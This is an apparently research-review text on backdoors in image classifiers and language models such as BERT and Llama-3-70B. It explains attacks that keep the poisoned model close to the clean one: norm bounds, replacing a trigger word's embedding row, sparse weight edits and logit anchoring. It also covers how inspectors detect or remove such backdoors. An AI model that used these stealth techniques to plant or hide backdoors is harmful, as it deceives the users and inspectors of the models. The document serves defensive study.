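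Zhang and colleagues work out these conditions only for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. The approximation also requires a small δ, and a deep network can have directions with almost no curvature, where dividing by the curvature gives enormous values. The argument makes a nearby solution plausible, but the evidence that one exists comes from experiments.

A nearby solution helps only if training stops there. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier work, which found that the distance the weights move grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Reaching a solution twice as far away therefore takes far more than twice as many steps, and training tends to settle in the first good solution it reaches.

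They measured the distances on a ResNet-34 image classifier whose clean version was 94.72% accurate on CIFAR-10. The penalty in the table is the squared L2 distance from the clean model, added to the loss, which discourages large changes without forbidding them.

| Start of poisoned training | L2 distance from the clean model | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean model | 2.109 | 99.35 | 94.79 |
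| clean model, with penalty | 1.096 | 98.21 | 94.22 |
| random weights | 44.10 | 99.57 | 94.74 |
| random weights, with penalty | 1.448 | 97.89 | 94.50 |

The backdoor works about equally well at a distance of 2.1 and at 44.1. ResNet-34 has about 21 million weights, so a distance of 2.1 corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.0005 per weight. The penalty halves this distance but lowers attack success by about one point and accuracy by half a point. It also brings a model that started from random weights to within 1.5 of the clean one, so a small distance does not prove that a checkpoint was derived from the reference model.

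The distance of 44.1 is not a sign of a backdoor either, because two clean models trained from different random starting points would normally be far apart as well. To judge the 2.1, an inspector would need to know how far the clean model moves in the same amount of further training without poisoning, which the comparison does not include.

Keeping the weights close to the originals may hurt performance less when the attacker has little data. With only 64 film reviews to train on, poisoned training cut BERT's accuracy from 93.59% to 78.91%. Adding the distance penalty gave 80.25%, with the trigger still working 99.26% of the time. The difference is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it may be luck, but these results show no sign of the competition that Garg and colleagues saw. Both versions lost so much accuracy that a careful user would easily notice.

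### Whether a small change is a hidden one

Garg's point about rounding is weak. Their example is a weight of 0.0000000149 that changes by a third when converted from 16 to 8 bits, but the absolute change is far below any ε they tested. The largest weight in their LSTM is about 3, and rounding a weight of that size to a common 16-bit format changes it by at most 0.001, the bound at which the attack failed.

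Rounding to 8 bits can hide larger changes. If one scale covers every weight from −3 to 3, rounding can shift a weight by about 0.012, slightly more than the ε = 0.01 at which the backdoor worked. Common formats use a separate scale for each small block of weights, which usually makes the errors much smaller. An inspector who has the original checkpoint can also round it the same way and compare the results.

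The LSTM's 2.34% weight change may also be large compared with benign fine-tunes. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that benign fine-tunes moved the weights by only 0.06% to 0.11% of the base weights' norm. The LSTM's change is more than twenty times that, although the models are too different for a direct comparison.

A backdoored model whose weights stay close to the clean model's can also be harder to detect by running it. Zhang and colleagues compared a backdoored model trained from scratch with two that started from the clean model, one of them trained with an extra term that kept its outputs close to the clean model's. One detection method feeds the model random noise and checks whether its predictions are suspiciously confident. It easily exposed the model trained from scratch but missed the other two. Those two were also harder to detect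 with a method that searches for one small image change that pushes all inputs into the target class.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean images completely removed the backdoor from the distant model and partly removed it from the ordinary nearby model, but did not remove it from the nearby model with tied outputs. A stronger repair, which uses a second clean model as a teacher, removed nearly all of it in every case. Nearness therefore seems to help against some tests of behaviour, although the models also differed in how they were trained. Neither detection method involved inspecting the weights, where a norm bound would probably matter most.

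In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) studied 12 attacks on image classifiers. Most of these attacks try to hide the trigger in the image or to make the model's internal response to triggered images resemble its response to clean ones. The researchers measured how much adding the trigger to an image changed the output, on average, of each of 512 neurons in a late layer. A neuron here is a channel, which responds to one kind of pattern across the whole image. In the backdoored models, some neurons reacted much more strongly to the trigger than any in a clean model.

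They then switched off the neurons with the strongest reactions. In all ten attacks they tested this way, some cut-off removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. The measurement requires the trigger, so an inspector could not use it to find an unknown backdoor, but it shows that these attacks leave a concentrated trace in the model even when the images look normal.

Some practical defences find part of that trace without the trigger. Xu and colleagues tested nine that prune or fine-tune the model, and each of the 12 attacks fell below 60% success against at least one of them. One pruning method, which needs only the checkpoint, calculates an upper limit on how much each neuron can amplify its input and removes the outliers. This cut nine attacks to below 10% success and one to 49%, but left two above 97%. The most reliable defence fine-tunes the model on clean images in a way that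 evens out unusually large weights. After it, no attack succeeded on more than 24% of triggered images. Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons, and it withstood most of these defences.

None of the 12 attacks uses Garg's bound, so the study does not show whether a norm-bounded backdoor has conspicuous neurons too. Arithmetic suggests it could. A neuron in the last layers of ResNet-18, the network Xu and colleagues mainly used, has 512 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 incoming weights. If each incoming value is 0.1 and every weight shifts by 0.005 in the same direction, the neuron's output changes by 4,608 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 2.3. The neuron may therefore respond quite differently even though no single weight has moved noticeably.

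Follow-up work by a partly overlapping team complicates the earlier findings. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured ten attacks on four image datasets. Attacks with nearly invisible triggers tended to stand out inside the model, while those with the faintest traces in the weights tended to need larger changes to the image.

Their figures also show how much detection depends on having the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the largest amplification limit in any layer was 6.09 for a clean model, 6.59 for a model with a simple patch trigger, and 5.76 for one that blends a faint pattern into the image, though both backdoors worked more than 94% of the time. An inspector with only the checkpoint could not have told the three models apart by this number. Pruning can do better because it targets outliers within each layer.

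One attack that Tajalli and colleagues tested changes a single channel in each layer, so it alters very few weights. Its trigger produced a peak response of 413 in the last convolutional layer, compared with at most 14.3 for the other attacks on CIFAR-10. Several of the other attacks left a stronger trace when the response was averaged over all the channels in that layer. An inspector who relies on averages may therefore miss a backdoor that a single extreme value would reveal.

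A norm bound also leaves the direction of the change unrestricted. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes detectors that treat all of a model's weights as a single list of features and look for a linear rule that separates clean models from poisoned ones. Such a rule can be highly sensitive to a small change in one direction and ignore a larger change in another. However, learning the rule requires comparable models already known to be clean or poisoned, which someone checking a single download is unlikely to have.

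## Changes confined to the trigger word's embedding

A norm bound keeps each change small but lets every weight change, so the model's answer to any text may shift a little. An attacker can instead limit the changes to weights that the model uses only when the trigger is present. This is easy in language models because each vocabulary entry has its own set of weights.

BERT's first layer stores the embeddings of its 30,522 vocabulary entries in a table called the embedding matrix, with one row of 768 numbers per entry. When BERT processes a text, it looks up only the rows for the entries in that text and passes them to the later layers.

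In an invented three-word embedding table, "good" is (0.9, 0.1), "film" is (0.2, 0.4) and the trigger "cf" is (0.0, 0.3). For the text "good film", the later layers receive (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). If an attacker changes the row for "cf" to (5, −7), the later layers still receive the same numbers for "good film", so the output is identical, whereas a norm bound or an accuracy requirement can only keep the outputs similar.

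The guarantee applies to vocabulary entries, which don't always correspond to words. For example, the academic abbreviation "cf." uses the same embedding row as the trigger "cf", because BERT treats the full stop as a separate entry.

### Replacing one row

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) used this property to build an attack in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*. The attack searches for values for the trigger's embedding row that minimise the triggered loss T and, unlike RIPPLES, leaves every other weight unchanged. If the clean texts never contain the trigger, the clean loss C does not depend on this row, so the condition on C is met automatically. The attacker therefore needs no data from the user's task to protect accuracy. In some tests, Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger into passages from Wikipedia.

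They first attacked finished BERT classifiers, with no fine-tuning afterwards, and ran BadNet for comparison.

| Task | Attacker's text | Original accuracy (%) | BadNet accuracy (%) | One-row accuracy (%) | One-row attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | same task | 92.55 | 91.51 | 92.55 | 100 |
| SST-2 | Wikipedia | 92.55 | 62.39 | 92.55 | 100 |
| IMDb | same task | 93.58 | 88.56 | 93.57 | 99.24 |
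| IMDb | Wikipedia | 93.58 | 50.08 | 93.57 | 98.61 |
| Amazon | same task | 97.03 | 96.42 | 97.00 | 100 |
| Amazon | Wikipedia | 97.03 | 89.25 | 97.00 | 99.94 |

Accuracy on SST-2 is identical, as expected from the argument. It drops by 0.01 points on IMDb, a handful of the 25,000 test reviews, and by 0.03 points on Amazon, about 120 of 400,000. These drops probably occur because the trigger's letters appear in a few of the test texts. If so, every text on which the two models disagree contains the trigger, and an inspector who can run both models could look for the entry those texts share.

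The attack can also plant several backdoors at once, each in its own row. On a five-class version of the film-review task, Yang and colleagues planted five triggers, one per class. The model assigned nearly all triggered inputs to the intended class, and accuracy stayed at 54.59%.

Next they fine-tuned poisoned models on clean data. On SST-2, the trigger still worked every time, whether the attacker had prepared with SST-2 or IMDb. On IMDb, it worked on 98.84% of inputs when the attacker had prepared with IMDb and 98.33% with SST-2. In the last case, BadNet's trigger worked on only 34.60% of inputs. RIPPLES reached 98.21%, about the same as the one-row attack, but its clean accuracy was 88.59%, compared with 93.40% for a clean model and 93.70% for the one-row attack.

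### Why fine-tuning rarely reaches the row

Let e be the trigger's row. The gradient of the clean loss with respect to e is a sum over the places where the trigger occurs in the user's training data:

∇ₑC = Σ ∂C/∂xⱼ, over all positions j that hold the trigger,

where xⱼ is the vector that the model reads at position j. If the trigger never occurs, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. The user can train for as long as they like without the task ever pushing the row back towards its original value.

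That protects the row but not necessarily the backdoor, which also depends on the later layers responding to the row in the same way, and fine-tuning changes those layers. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the changes were evidently too small to matter, but a higher learning rate might do more damage, as it did to RIPPLES.

There are also exceptions to the zero gradient:

- Weight decay acts on the row at every step, whether or not the data contain the word. The effect is usually tiny. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, a row loses about 0.2% of its length over 10,000 steps and keeps its direction.
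- Some language models have tied embeddings, meaning that they use the same matrix to read words and to predict them. The model then scores every vocabulary entry at every prediction, so a changed row slightly alters the probabilities of all the other words, and exact equality is lost. Training also moves the row at every step, although only slightly if the model considers the word very unlikely. BERT ties its embeddings for predicting missing words, but a classifier built on BERT doesn't use that part.
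- A common word will probably occur in the user's data, where the correct labels work against the backdoor. If the user freezes the embedding matrix and trains only other weights, though, even a common word's row stays as the attacker left it.

### A few weights anywhere in the model

In the one-row attack, the attacker chooses in advance which weights to change. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Surgery*, limited only the number of changed weights, the L0 norm, and let training determine which ones. Their best method first trains all the weights, then repeatedly restores the original values of those that have changed least, until only the permitted number still differ.

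They also measured instance-wise consistency, as the correlation between the two models' scores on each clean input. A value of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together perfectly. These are their results for BERT on SST-2, with "cf" as the trigger:

| Weights changed, of 110 million | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.03 | | |
| all | 90.14 | 100 | 0.511 |
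| 22 million, by penalising the total change | 92.09 | 92.34 | 0.984 |
| 1 million, picked at random | 91.97 | 100 | 0.818 |
| 100,000, picked at random | 84.40 | 68.24 | 0.434 |
| 1,000, picked during training | 92.09 | 99.55 | 0.920 |

If each sentence is scored as right or wrong, a consistency of 0.511 means that the two models differ on about 70 of the 872 test sentences, and 0.920 means they differ on about 10. The choice of weights matters more than their number, since changing 1,000 well-chosen weights produces a far more effective backdoor than changing 100,000 random ones. Changing fewer weights doesn't always improve consistency. The version with 22 million changed weights is the most consistent with the original, though its trigger fails more often.

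More than half of the 1,000 weights were in the embedding row for "cf", although the method does not specifically target that row. The remaining few hundred may explain why consistency is below 1, because ordinary sentences use at least some of them.

Image models have no vocabulary, so they have no weights that ordinary inputs are certain not to use. On CIFAR-10 photographs, Zhang, Ren and colleagues got a trigger to work on 95.51% of images by changing three of 11 million weights, but accuracy fell from 93.87% to 91.47% and consistency was only 0.683. The text and image experiments were both on finished classifiers, so they don't show whether such sparse changes survive fine-tuning.

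### Everyday words in large models

*TrojFM* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied the embedding attack to much larger language models, including Llama-3-70B and Mistral-8×22B. One row of Llama-3-70B's embedding matrix holds 8,192 of the model's 70 billion weights, or about one in 8.5 million. Without choosing a target label, the attacker makes all triggered inputs produce a similar internal state at the end of the text, so they tend to get similar answers regardless of their content.

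Nie and colleagues count the attack as successful when the model assigns a triggered input to the most common class. The attack succeeded on 86% to 94% of SST-2 sentences and 80% to 98% of news headlines. The SST-2 figures are less impressive than they look, because a model with no backdoor would score around 50% on a balanced two-class task. After fine-tuning, the three largest models kept 94% to 99% of the attack success rate on these tasks.

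The triggers are ordinary words such as "literally" and "invariably", which look less odd in a sentence than "cf". But the poisoned model then no longer exactly matches the original on much ordinary text, and a user could set off the backdoor by accident. Accuracy on the two classification tasks stayed within 0.6 points of the original, so a benchmark would not raise suspicion. However, Llama-3-70B's accuracy at predicting the next word of Wikipedia text fell from 65.6% to 61.3%, while the other three models lost less than a point.

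Nie and colleagues describe the effect on normal use as almost zero, which seems generous for Llama-3-70B, where performance drops by four points. Changing the embedding of one adverb can hardly account for a drop that large. The tokenizer may split the trigger into pieces that many other words share, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that such triggers cause some harm.

A later attack, EmbedX, links many words, including spelling variants and equivalents in other languages, to one planted vector. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, the attack keeps a high success rate after fine-tuning. If the words' embedding rows end up nearly identical, an inspector could search for unrelated words whose rows nearly match, without needing the original model.

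### Comparing rows with the original

Yang and colleagues rescale the new row to the length of the old one, so an inspector who has only the checkpoint cannot find it by looking for unusually long rows. Its direction can still be very different. If the new row is at a right angle to the original, their difference is about 1.41 times as long as either row. Someone with the original weights can subtract one embedding matrix from the other and find one nonzero row among 30,521 rows of zeros. If nothing else has changed, copying the original row back removes the backdoor completely.

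A checkpoint that someone has also fine-tuned is harder to judge, because many rows will have moved for innocent reasons. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, deal with this by taking each word's frequency into account. Training updates a common word's row more often, so by the same logarithmic rule as for whole models, it should move further. They therefore give each word i the score

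‖δᵢ‖₂ / log max(fᵢ, 20),

where δᵢ is the change in its row and fᵢ is its count in a large body of ordinary text. The minimum of 20 stops very rare words from getting huge scores just because the logarithm is close to zero.

Suppose the embedding of a common word with a count of 1,000,000 has moved by 0.69, and that of a rare word with a count of 20 has moved by 0.90. Dividing each distance by the natural logarithm of the word's count (13.8 and 3.0) gives scores of 0.05 and 0.30. The rare word looks six times as suspicious, although its embedding moved only about 30% further.

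On a backdoored SST-2 model, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and the other words scored below 0.1. This gap is wide, but it comes from one example, and the paper sets no threshold for calling a checkpoint poisoned. The defence resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values whether or not there is a backdoor. This is a sensible way to avoid false alarms, but an inspector who wants to know whether a checkpoint is poisoned would first have to score some clean fine-tuned models.

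The full defence also replaces a random share of the other weights with the originals and then fine-tunes on 64 clean sentences. Against the one-row attack on SST-2, it cut attack success from 100% to 14.25% and accuracy from 92.55% to 89.56%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 100%. Without the embedding reset, mixing and fine-tuning reduced attack success only to 44.63%, and a variant that keeps the most-changed weights left it at 100%. Those weights are likely to include the trigger's row, which would explain the variant's failure.

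An attacker can weaken the test by limiting how far the trigger word's embedding moves, but the full defence still cut that attack's success rate to 21.85% on SST-2. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) reports a later method that also uses the original weights and outperforms Fine-mixing in nearly all of its comparisons.

Yang and colleagues suggest a check that doesn't need the original checkpoint, much like Kurita and colleagues' vocabulary scan. The one-row attack is easy to detect this way because its trigger works on nearly every input.

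### When the backdoor is not in the row

*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses embedding rows to defend against a different threat, in which the model is clean but some of the user's training examples are poisoned. The defence trains only the embedding matrix on the suspect data and flags the rows that change most. It then replaces the most-changed values in those rows with values from the row for the padding token, which fills empty space in the input. On SST-2, this cut a rare-word trigger's success rate from 100% to 5.97% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

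When Jiang and colleagues trained only the embeddings on poisoned data, the trigger rows moved nearly 0.1 further than clean rows, compared with a gap of about 0.01 when they trained the whole model. In a checkpoint backdoored by training all the weights, the trigger rows therefore stand out much less, and comparing rows could miss the backdoor.

Resetting rows may not remove such a backdoor even if the inspector flags the right ones. Jiang and colleagues tried this on a model whose trigger was a sentence of common words, "I watched a 3D movie". After they restored the flagged rows to their original values, the attack still succeeded 99.88% of the time. Replacing the rows with padding cut the success rate to 4.91%. The later layers had apparently learned to respond to the original rows. For backdoors like this, an inspector needs a test that can find the trigger in other weights, such as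 the one Khilar developed.

### A few large changes or many small ones

A weight difference with an L2 norm of 1 changes each weight by about 0.0001 if spread over all of BERT, but by about 0.036 if confined to a single embedding row. The concentrated change is easy to find by comparing individual rows.

Changing one row is therefore a poor choice for a copy of a famous model, because anyone can download the original and compare the two. It makes more sense in a specialised model with no public original, where tests on ordinary text reveal nothing and fine-tuning seldom touches the row, though an inspector can still scan the vocabulary for words that flip labels. Many small changes are harder to spot by subtracting the original weights, especially among the changes from honest fine-tuning, but they also affect the model's answers to ordinary text. An attacker who spreads the backdoor has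 to train the model to keep those answers close to the original's, and can no longer guarantee that they are identical.

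## Logit anchoring, which matches the clean model's outputs input by input

Inspectors usually measure accuracy to judge whether a poisoned model still treats ordinary inputs as the clean one does, but equal accuracy is weak evidence of this. If two models are each right on 900 of 1,000 inputs, there can be as many as 200 inputs that only one of them gets right, or about 180 if their mistakes are unrelated.

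*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with quantized copies of themselves. Accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches largely cancel out because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. Quantizing the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits changed 13.2% of its wrong answers on a multiple-choice exam, some of them to the correct option, compared with 5.0% of its right answers.

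A poisoned checkpoint can therefore pass an accuracy check and still fail an input-by-input comparison with the clean model. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues explained why a backdoored model can lie so close to the clean one, and proposed logit anchoring to keep the two models' outputs close on each clean input.

### The anchoring loss

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of (2, 0) give probabilities of 88.1% and 11.9%.

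Let sᵢ be the clean model's logit for class i on some input, and sᵢ* the poisoned model's logit for the same class and input. The anchoring loss is the squared difference, summed over the classes:

A = Σᵢ (sᵢ* − sᵢ)².

The attacker minimises

(L + λA) / (1 + λ),

where L is the ordinary training loss on clean and triggered examples together, A is averaged over the clean examples only, and λ is the anchoring weight. The penalty doesn't apply to triggered inputs, so the two models are free to differ there.

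Garg's loss also uses the clean model's answer as its target, mistakes included, but it compares probabilities. Comparing logits is stricter, because moving the logits from (2, 0) to (3, 1) leaves both probabilities unchanged but adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the anchoring loss.

### Why matching logits also matches probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the poisoned model's probabilities pᵢ* are from the clean model's probabilities pᵢ:

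KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / pᵢ*).

It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Zhang and colleagues show that the anchoring loss limits it. Write εᵢ for the change in logit i, and ε̄ for the average change, with each class weighted by its clean probability. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ pᵢ (εᵢ − ε̄)².

This is half the variance of the logit changes. The variance is at most the average of the squared changes, and each pᵢ is at most 1, so the KL divergence is at most about ½ Σᵢ εᵢ², which is half the anchoring loss. For a simple linear model, they find that the same variance expression approximates the rise in clean loss, so anchoring should also help preserve average accuracy.

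Suppose the logits move from (2, 0) to (2.1, −0.1). The first class's probability rises from 88.1% to 90.0%, and the KL divergence is about 0.002. The anchoring loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which bounds the divergence at 0.01, about five times its true value.

The original proof covers only small changes. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for changes of any size. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax probabilities move at most half as far as the logits do. A standard argument then gives a tighter bound, in which the KL divergence is at most a quarter of the anchoring loss, or 0.005 in the example.

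A small KL divergence, however, doesn't guarantee a small anchoring loss. If the logits move from (10, 0) to (12, 0), the anchoring loss is 4 but the KL divergence is only about 0.00005, because the model was almost certain of its answer both before and after.

The difference between matching probabilities and matching logits could matter to an inspector who looks inside the model. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs pairs of models with arbitrarily small KL divergence whose internal representations cannot be aligned by any linear transformation. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small enough logit distance rules this out for the last layer. An attacker who matches only probabilities may therefore leave internal differences that show up on clean inputs, while one who matches logits probably leaves fewer. Nielsen and colleagues tested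 this on models trained to copy other models, not on backdoored models.

### Close in weights, different in behaviour

Zhang and colleagues used five measures of instance-wise consistency: the squared distance between the two models' logits, the squared distance between their probabilities, the KL divergence, a two-way version of that divergence, and the correlation between the models' correctness on each test input.

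In the main image experiment, the attacker has a clean ResNet-34 and only 640 CIFAR-10 images. The table compares anchoring with plain poisoning (BadNet) and three other ways of limiting side effects. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most heavily in the weights that most affect the clean loss, and the sparse method is a version of *Neural Network Surgery*.

| Method | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | L2 weight distance | Logit distance | KL | Correlation |
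|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean model | | 94.72 | | | | |
| plain poisoning | 97.63 | 93.58 | 1.510 | 1.387 | 0.071 | 0.697 |
| L2 penalty | 93.48 | 93.68 | 0.879 | 1.158 | 0.063 | 0.729 |
| elastic weight consolidation | 95.20 | 93.81 | 1.420 | 1.420 | 0.059 | 0.739 |
| sparse changes | 97.67 | 93.89 | 1.449 | 1.207 | 0.055 | 0.752 |
| anchoring | 97.28 | 94.41 | 1.331 | 0.356 | 0.014 | 0.859 |

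The correlations can be converted into image counts if each of the 10,000 test images is scored as right or wrong. The plainly poisoned model gets 114 fewer images right than the clean model. It makes about 226 new mistakes and corrects about 112 of the clean model's, so the two differ on about 340 images. The anchored model differs from the clean model on about 145 images and gets 31 fewer right.

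The L2 penalty gives the smallest weight distance, 0.879 against 1.331 for anchoring, but its logit distance is more than three times that of anchoring. A model with weights closer to the clean model's can therefore behave less like it, because outputs are far more sensitive to some directions of weight change than to others, and the L2 norm treats all directions alike.

The contrast is sharper when the attacker has the full training set. In that case, anchoring moved the weights slightly further than plain poisoning did (2.233 against 2.109) but produced a smaller logit distance (0.371 against 0.998). An inspector who compared only the weights would think the anchored model had been altered more.

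Accuracy can be misleading in the same way. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues anchored the poisoned model to a different clean ResNet-34 instead of the one the attack started from. Its accuracy was 94.52%, slightly better than with ordinary anchoring, but its correlation with the original model was only 0.742. When they anchored the model's internal states as well as its logits, the correlation was 0.702 or 0.773, depending on how they averaged the layers. The correlations may have been this low because so many constraints interfere with learning the backdoor.

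The logit distances are probably averages per class rather than sums. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the model with plain poisoning has a KL divergence of 0.684 and a logit distance of 0.678. If the distance were a sum, the KL divergence could be at most half of it. Logit distances are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of classes.

### When the attacker has little data

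The other four datasets show how much anchoring depends on the attacker's clean examples.

| Dataset and attacker's data | Clean model's accuracy (%) | Plain poisoning (%) | Anchoring (%) | Correlation, plain | Correlation, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 640 images | 78.79 | 75.90 | 78.30 | 0.775 | 0.916 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 640 images | 66.27 | 53.39 | 55.42 | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| IMDb, 64 sentences | 93.59 | 78.91 | 84.85 | 0.350 | 0.470 |
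| SST-2, 64 sentences | 92.32 | 87.61 | 88.53 | 0.676 | 0.707 |

On CIFAR-100, anchoring recovers most of the lost accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, where 640 images come to about three per class, the anchored model is still almost 11 points worse than the clean one. On IMDb, accuracy falls from 93.59% to 84.85% even with anchoring, a drop that any user who knew the clean model's accuracy would notice. The correlation of 0.470 means that one model is right and the other wrong on about one review in nine.

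However, the IMDb figure seems to come from an unlucky run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment five times with different data, anchored accuracy averaged 89.38%, with a standard deviation of 2.33 points, so the typical loss with anchoring is closer to four points than nine. Plain poisoning averaged 79.70%. On SST-2 the repeats averaged 87.20%, about five points below the clean model. Both losses exceed the two points Kurita and colleagues allowed when tuning RIPPLe.

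Anchoring probably fails here because the penalty covers only the clean examples the attacker has. BERT has so many weights that it can match the clean model on all 64 sentences and still drift on others. An inspector who can run both models should therefore compare them on text the attacker is unlikely to have used, such as text from the inspector's own work.

The method with the smallest logit distance doesn't always do best on other measures. On IMDb, anchoring had the smallest logit distance of the five methods, but its KL divergence was 0.702, higher than the sparse method's 0.534. The bound is loose enough to allow this.

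### The anchoring weight

The weight λ sets the trade-off between the backdoor's effectiveness and consistency with the clean model. When λ is zero, the attack is plain poisoning. When λ is very large, the training loss has little influence, and the best solution is close to the clean model, which has no backdoor. As Zhang and colleagues raised λ between these extremes, the poisoned model agreed more closely with the clean one, but eventually the trigger began to fail more often.

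At the chosen values, logit anchoring reduced attack success only slightly, from 97.63% to 97.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.30% to 94.10% on CIFAR-100. But the chosen value differed by a factor of 250 between the two datasets, so a value that suits one task may be far too weak or too strong for another.

In principle there need not be any trade-off, since the penalty applies to clean inputs and the backdoor to triggered ones. The attack on a single embedding row avoids it almost entirely, because clean text doesn't use that row. In an image classifier the same weights process both kinds of input, so a change that strengthens the trigger usually disturbs other answers a little. (Null-space edits, a later technique, restrict the directions in which the weights may move instead of adding a penalty.)

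Zhang and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of attack success and clean accuracy. They did not include instance-wise consistency in that sum, so an attacker who would accept a less reliable trigger could probably match the clean model more closely than their results suggest.

### Detection and removal

Zhang and colleagues' random-noise test missed the anchored model, whose outputs are tied to the clean model's. This model was also the hardest of their three backdoored models to detect by searching for a single change that, applied to any image, moves it into the target class. Neither method compares the suspect model with a clean one. The noise test counts the noise images that the suspect classifies with more than 95% confidence.

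Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images didn't remove the anchored backdoor, and the first-order formula behind RIPPLe may explain why. In that formula, the effect of a fine-tuning step on the backdoor depends on the gradient of the clean loss. If anchoring has kept the model close to a minimum of that loss, the gradient is close to zero and fine-tuning has little effect. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

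Neural attention distillation removed the backdoor almost completely. It also fine-tunes the suspect on clean images, but it trains the suspect's attention maps to match those of a teacher model. These maps show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. Matching them gives the suspect a training signal even on images it already classifies correctly.

The test favored the defender, though, because the teacher was a separate clean ResNet-34. A user who has such a model may not need the suspect model. In the method's original form, the teacher is a copy of the suspect model that the user has fine-tuned on clean data. Fine-tuning leaves the anchored backdoor in place, so this teacher would still contain it, and the repair might work less well.

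*MBTSAD* (2025) adapts attention distillation to language models for users who have a little clean data but cannot get the original weights. This can happen when someone has pruned the model or changed its architecture, leaving no clean version with matching weights.

In the 2022 paper *Fine-mixing*, Zhang and colleagues retested anchoring directly. They planted a trigger word in BERT with and without anchoring, then tried several repairs that used 64 clean examples. The two tasks were SST-2, in which the model classifies sentiment, and QNLI, in which it decides whether a sentence answers a question. The table gives attack success in percent.

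| Task and backdoor | Before repair | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, plain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 14.19 |
| SST-2, anchored | 100 | 100 | 100 | 16.22 |
| QNLI, plain | 99.98 | 100 | 99.96 | 21.77 |
| QNLI, anchored | 100 | 100 | 100 | 21.36 |

Anchoring gave no measurable advantage in persistence here, because the plain backdoor also survived everything except Fine-mixing, which replaces some of the suspect model's weights with the original pretrained ones. Fine-mixing worked whether or not the attacker had used anchoring, but it lowered the anchored model's accuracy by about two points on SST-2 and by ten on QNLI, from 91.05% to 80.93%.

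Anchoring did improve accuracy before the repair. On SST-2, the anchored model scored 92.09%, close to the clean model's 92.32%, while the model poisoned without anchoring scored 89.79%.

Anchoring also does not protect the backdoor against a filter that removes suspicious words from the input. One such filter cut the anchored backdoor's success rate on SST-2 from 100% to 11.03%, with a clean accuracy of 89.11%.

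### What later work has measured

These 2021 and 2022 results come from classifiers with at most about 110 million weights, far smaller than the language models people now download. Later studies have used the same idea in other settings, but none of those discussed below repeats the original comparison on a large language model.

*Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (Ermilova, Kovtun et al., 2024) measures how often poisoned and clean models give a bank customer the same label, using small models that predict facts about customers from their card transactions. When predicting which customers would leave the bank, the two models agreed on only 62.3% of customers. Two unrelated models that were each right 64% of the time, about the clean model's accuracy, would agree on roughly 54%. Agreement was higher on the other two tasks, at 75.2% and 87.4%.

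Ermilova and colleagues then penalized differences between the two models' probabilities, which is close to anchoring. They report that this raised agreement only slightly. Changing only the embeddings of rare transaction codes kept the two models almost identical on clean data, as with the one-row attack on BERT, but the backdoor worked well on only one of their three datasets.

Logit anchoring has also been used in attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes VLOOD, an attack whose loss includes the KL divergence between the clean and poisoned models' outputs on clean samples. The aim is to preserve normal behaviour when the attacker has only a little data and that data is unlike what the model was trained on. Judging by the IMDb and Tiny-ImageNet results, anchoring would probably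 struggle under these conditions.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) gives better evidence on how to interpret these measures for large language models. Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies and counted how often the most likely next token (a word or word piece) changed. This rate closely followed total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The median ratio of changed tokens to total variation was 1.05, so an average total variation of 0.02 means about 2% of the model's top choices have changed.

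The KL divergence is harder to interpret. It grows with the square of the logit changes, so the share of changed choices follows its square root, multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. A KL divergence of 0.01 could mean that 1.3% to 5.7% of choices have changed. An inspector who can run both models should report total variation or count the changes. Felicio's copies did not contain backdoors, and the ratio might differ for a model that an attacker had trained to preserve its top choices.

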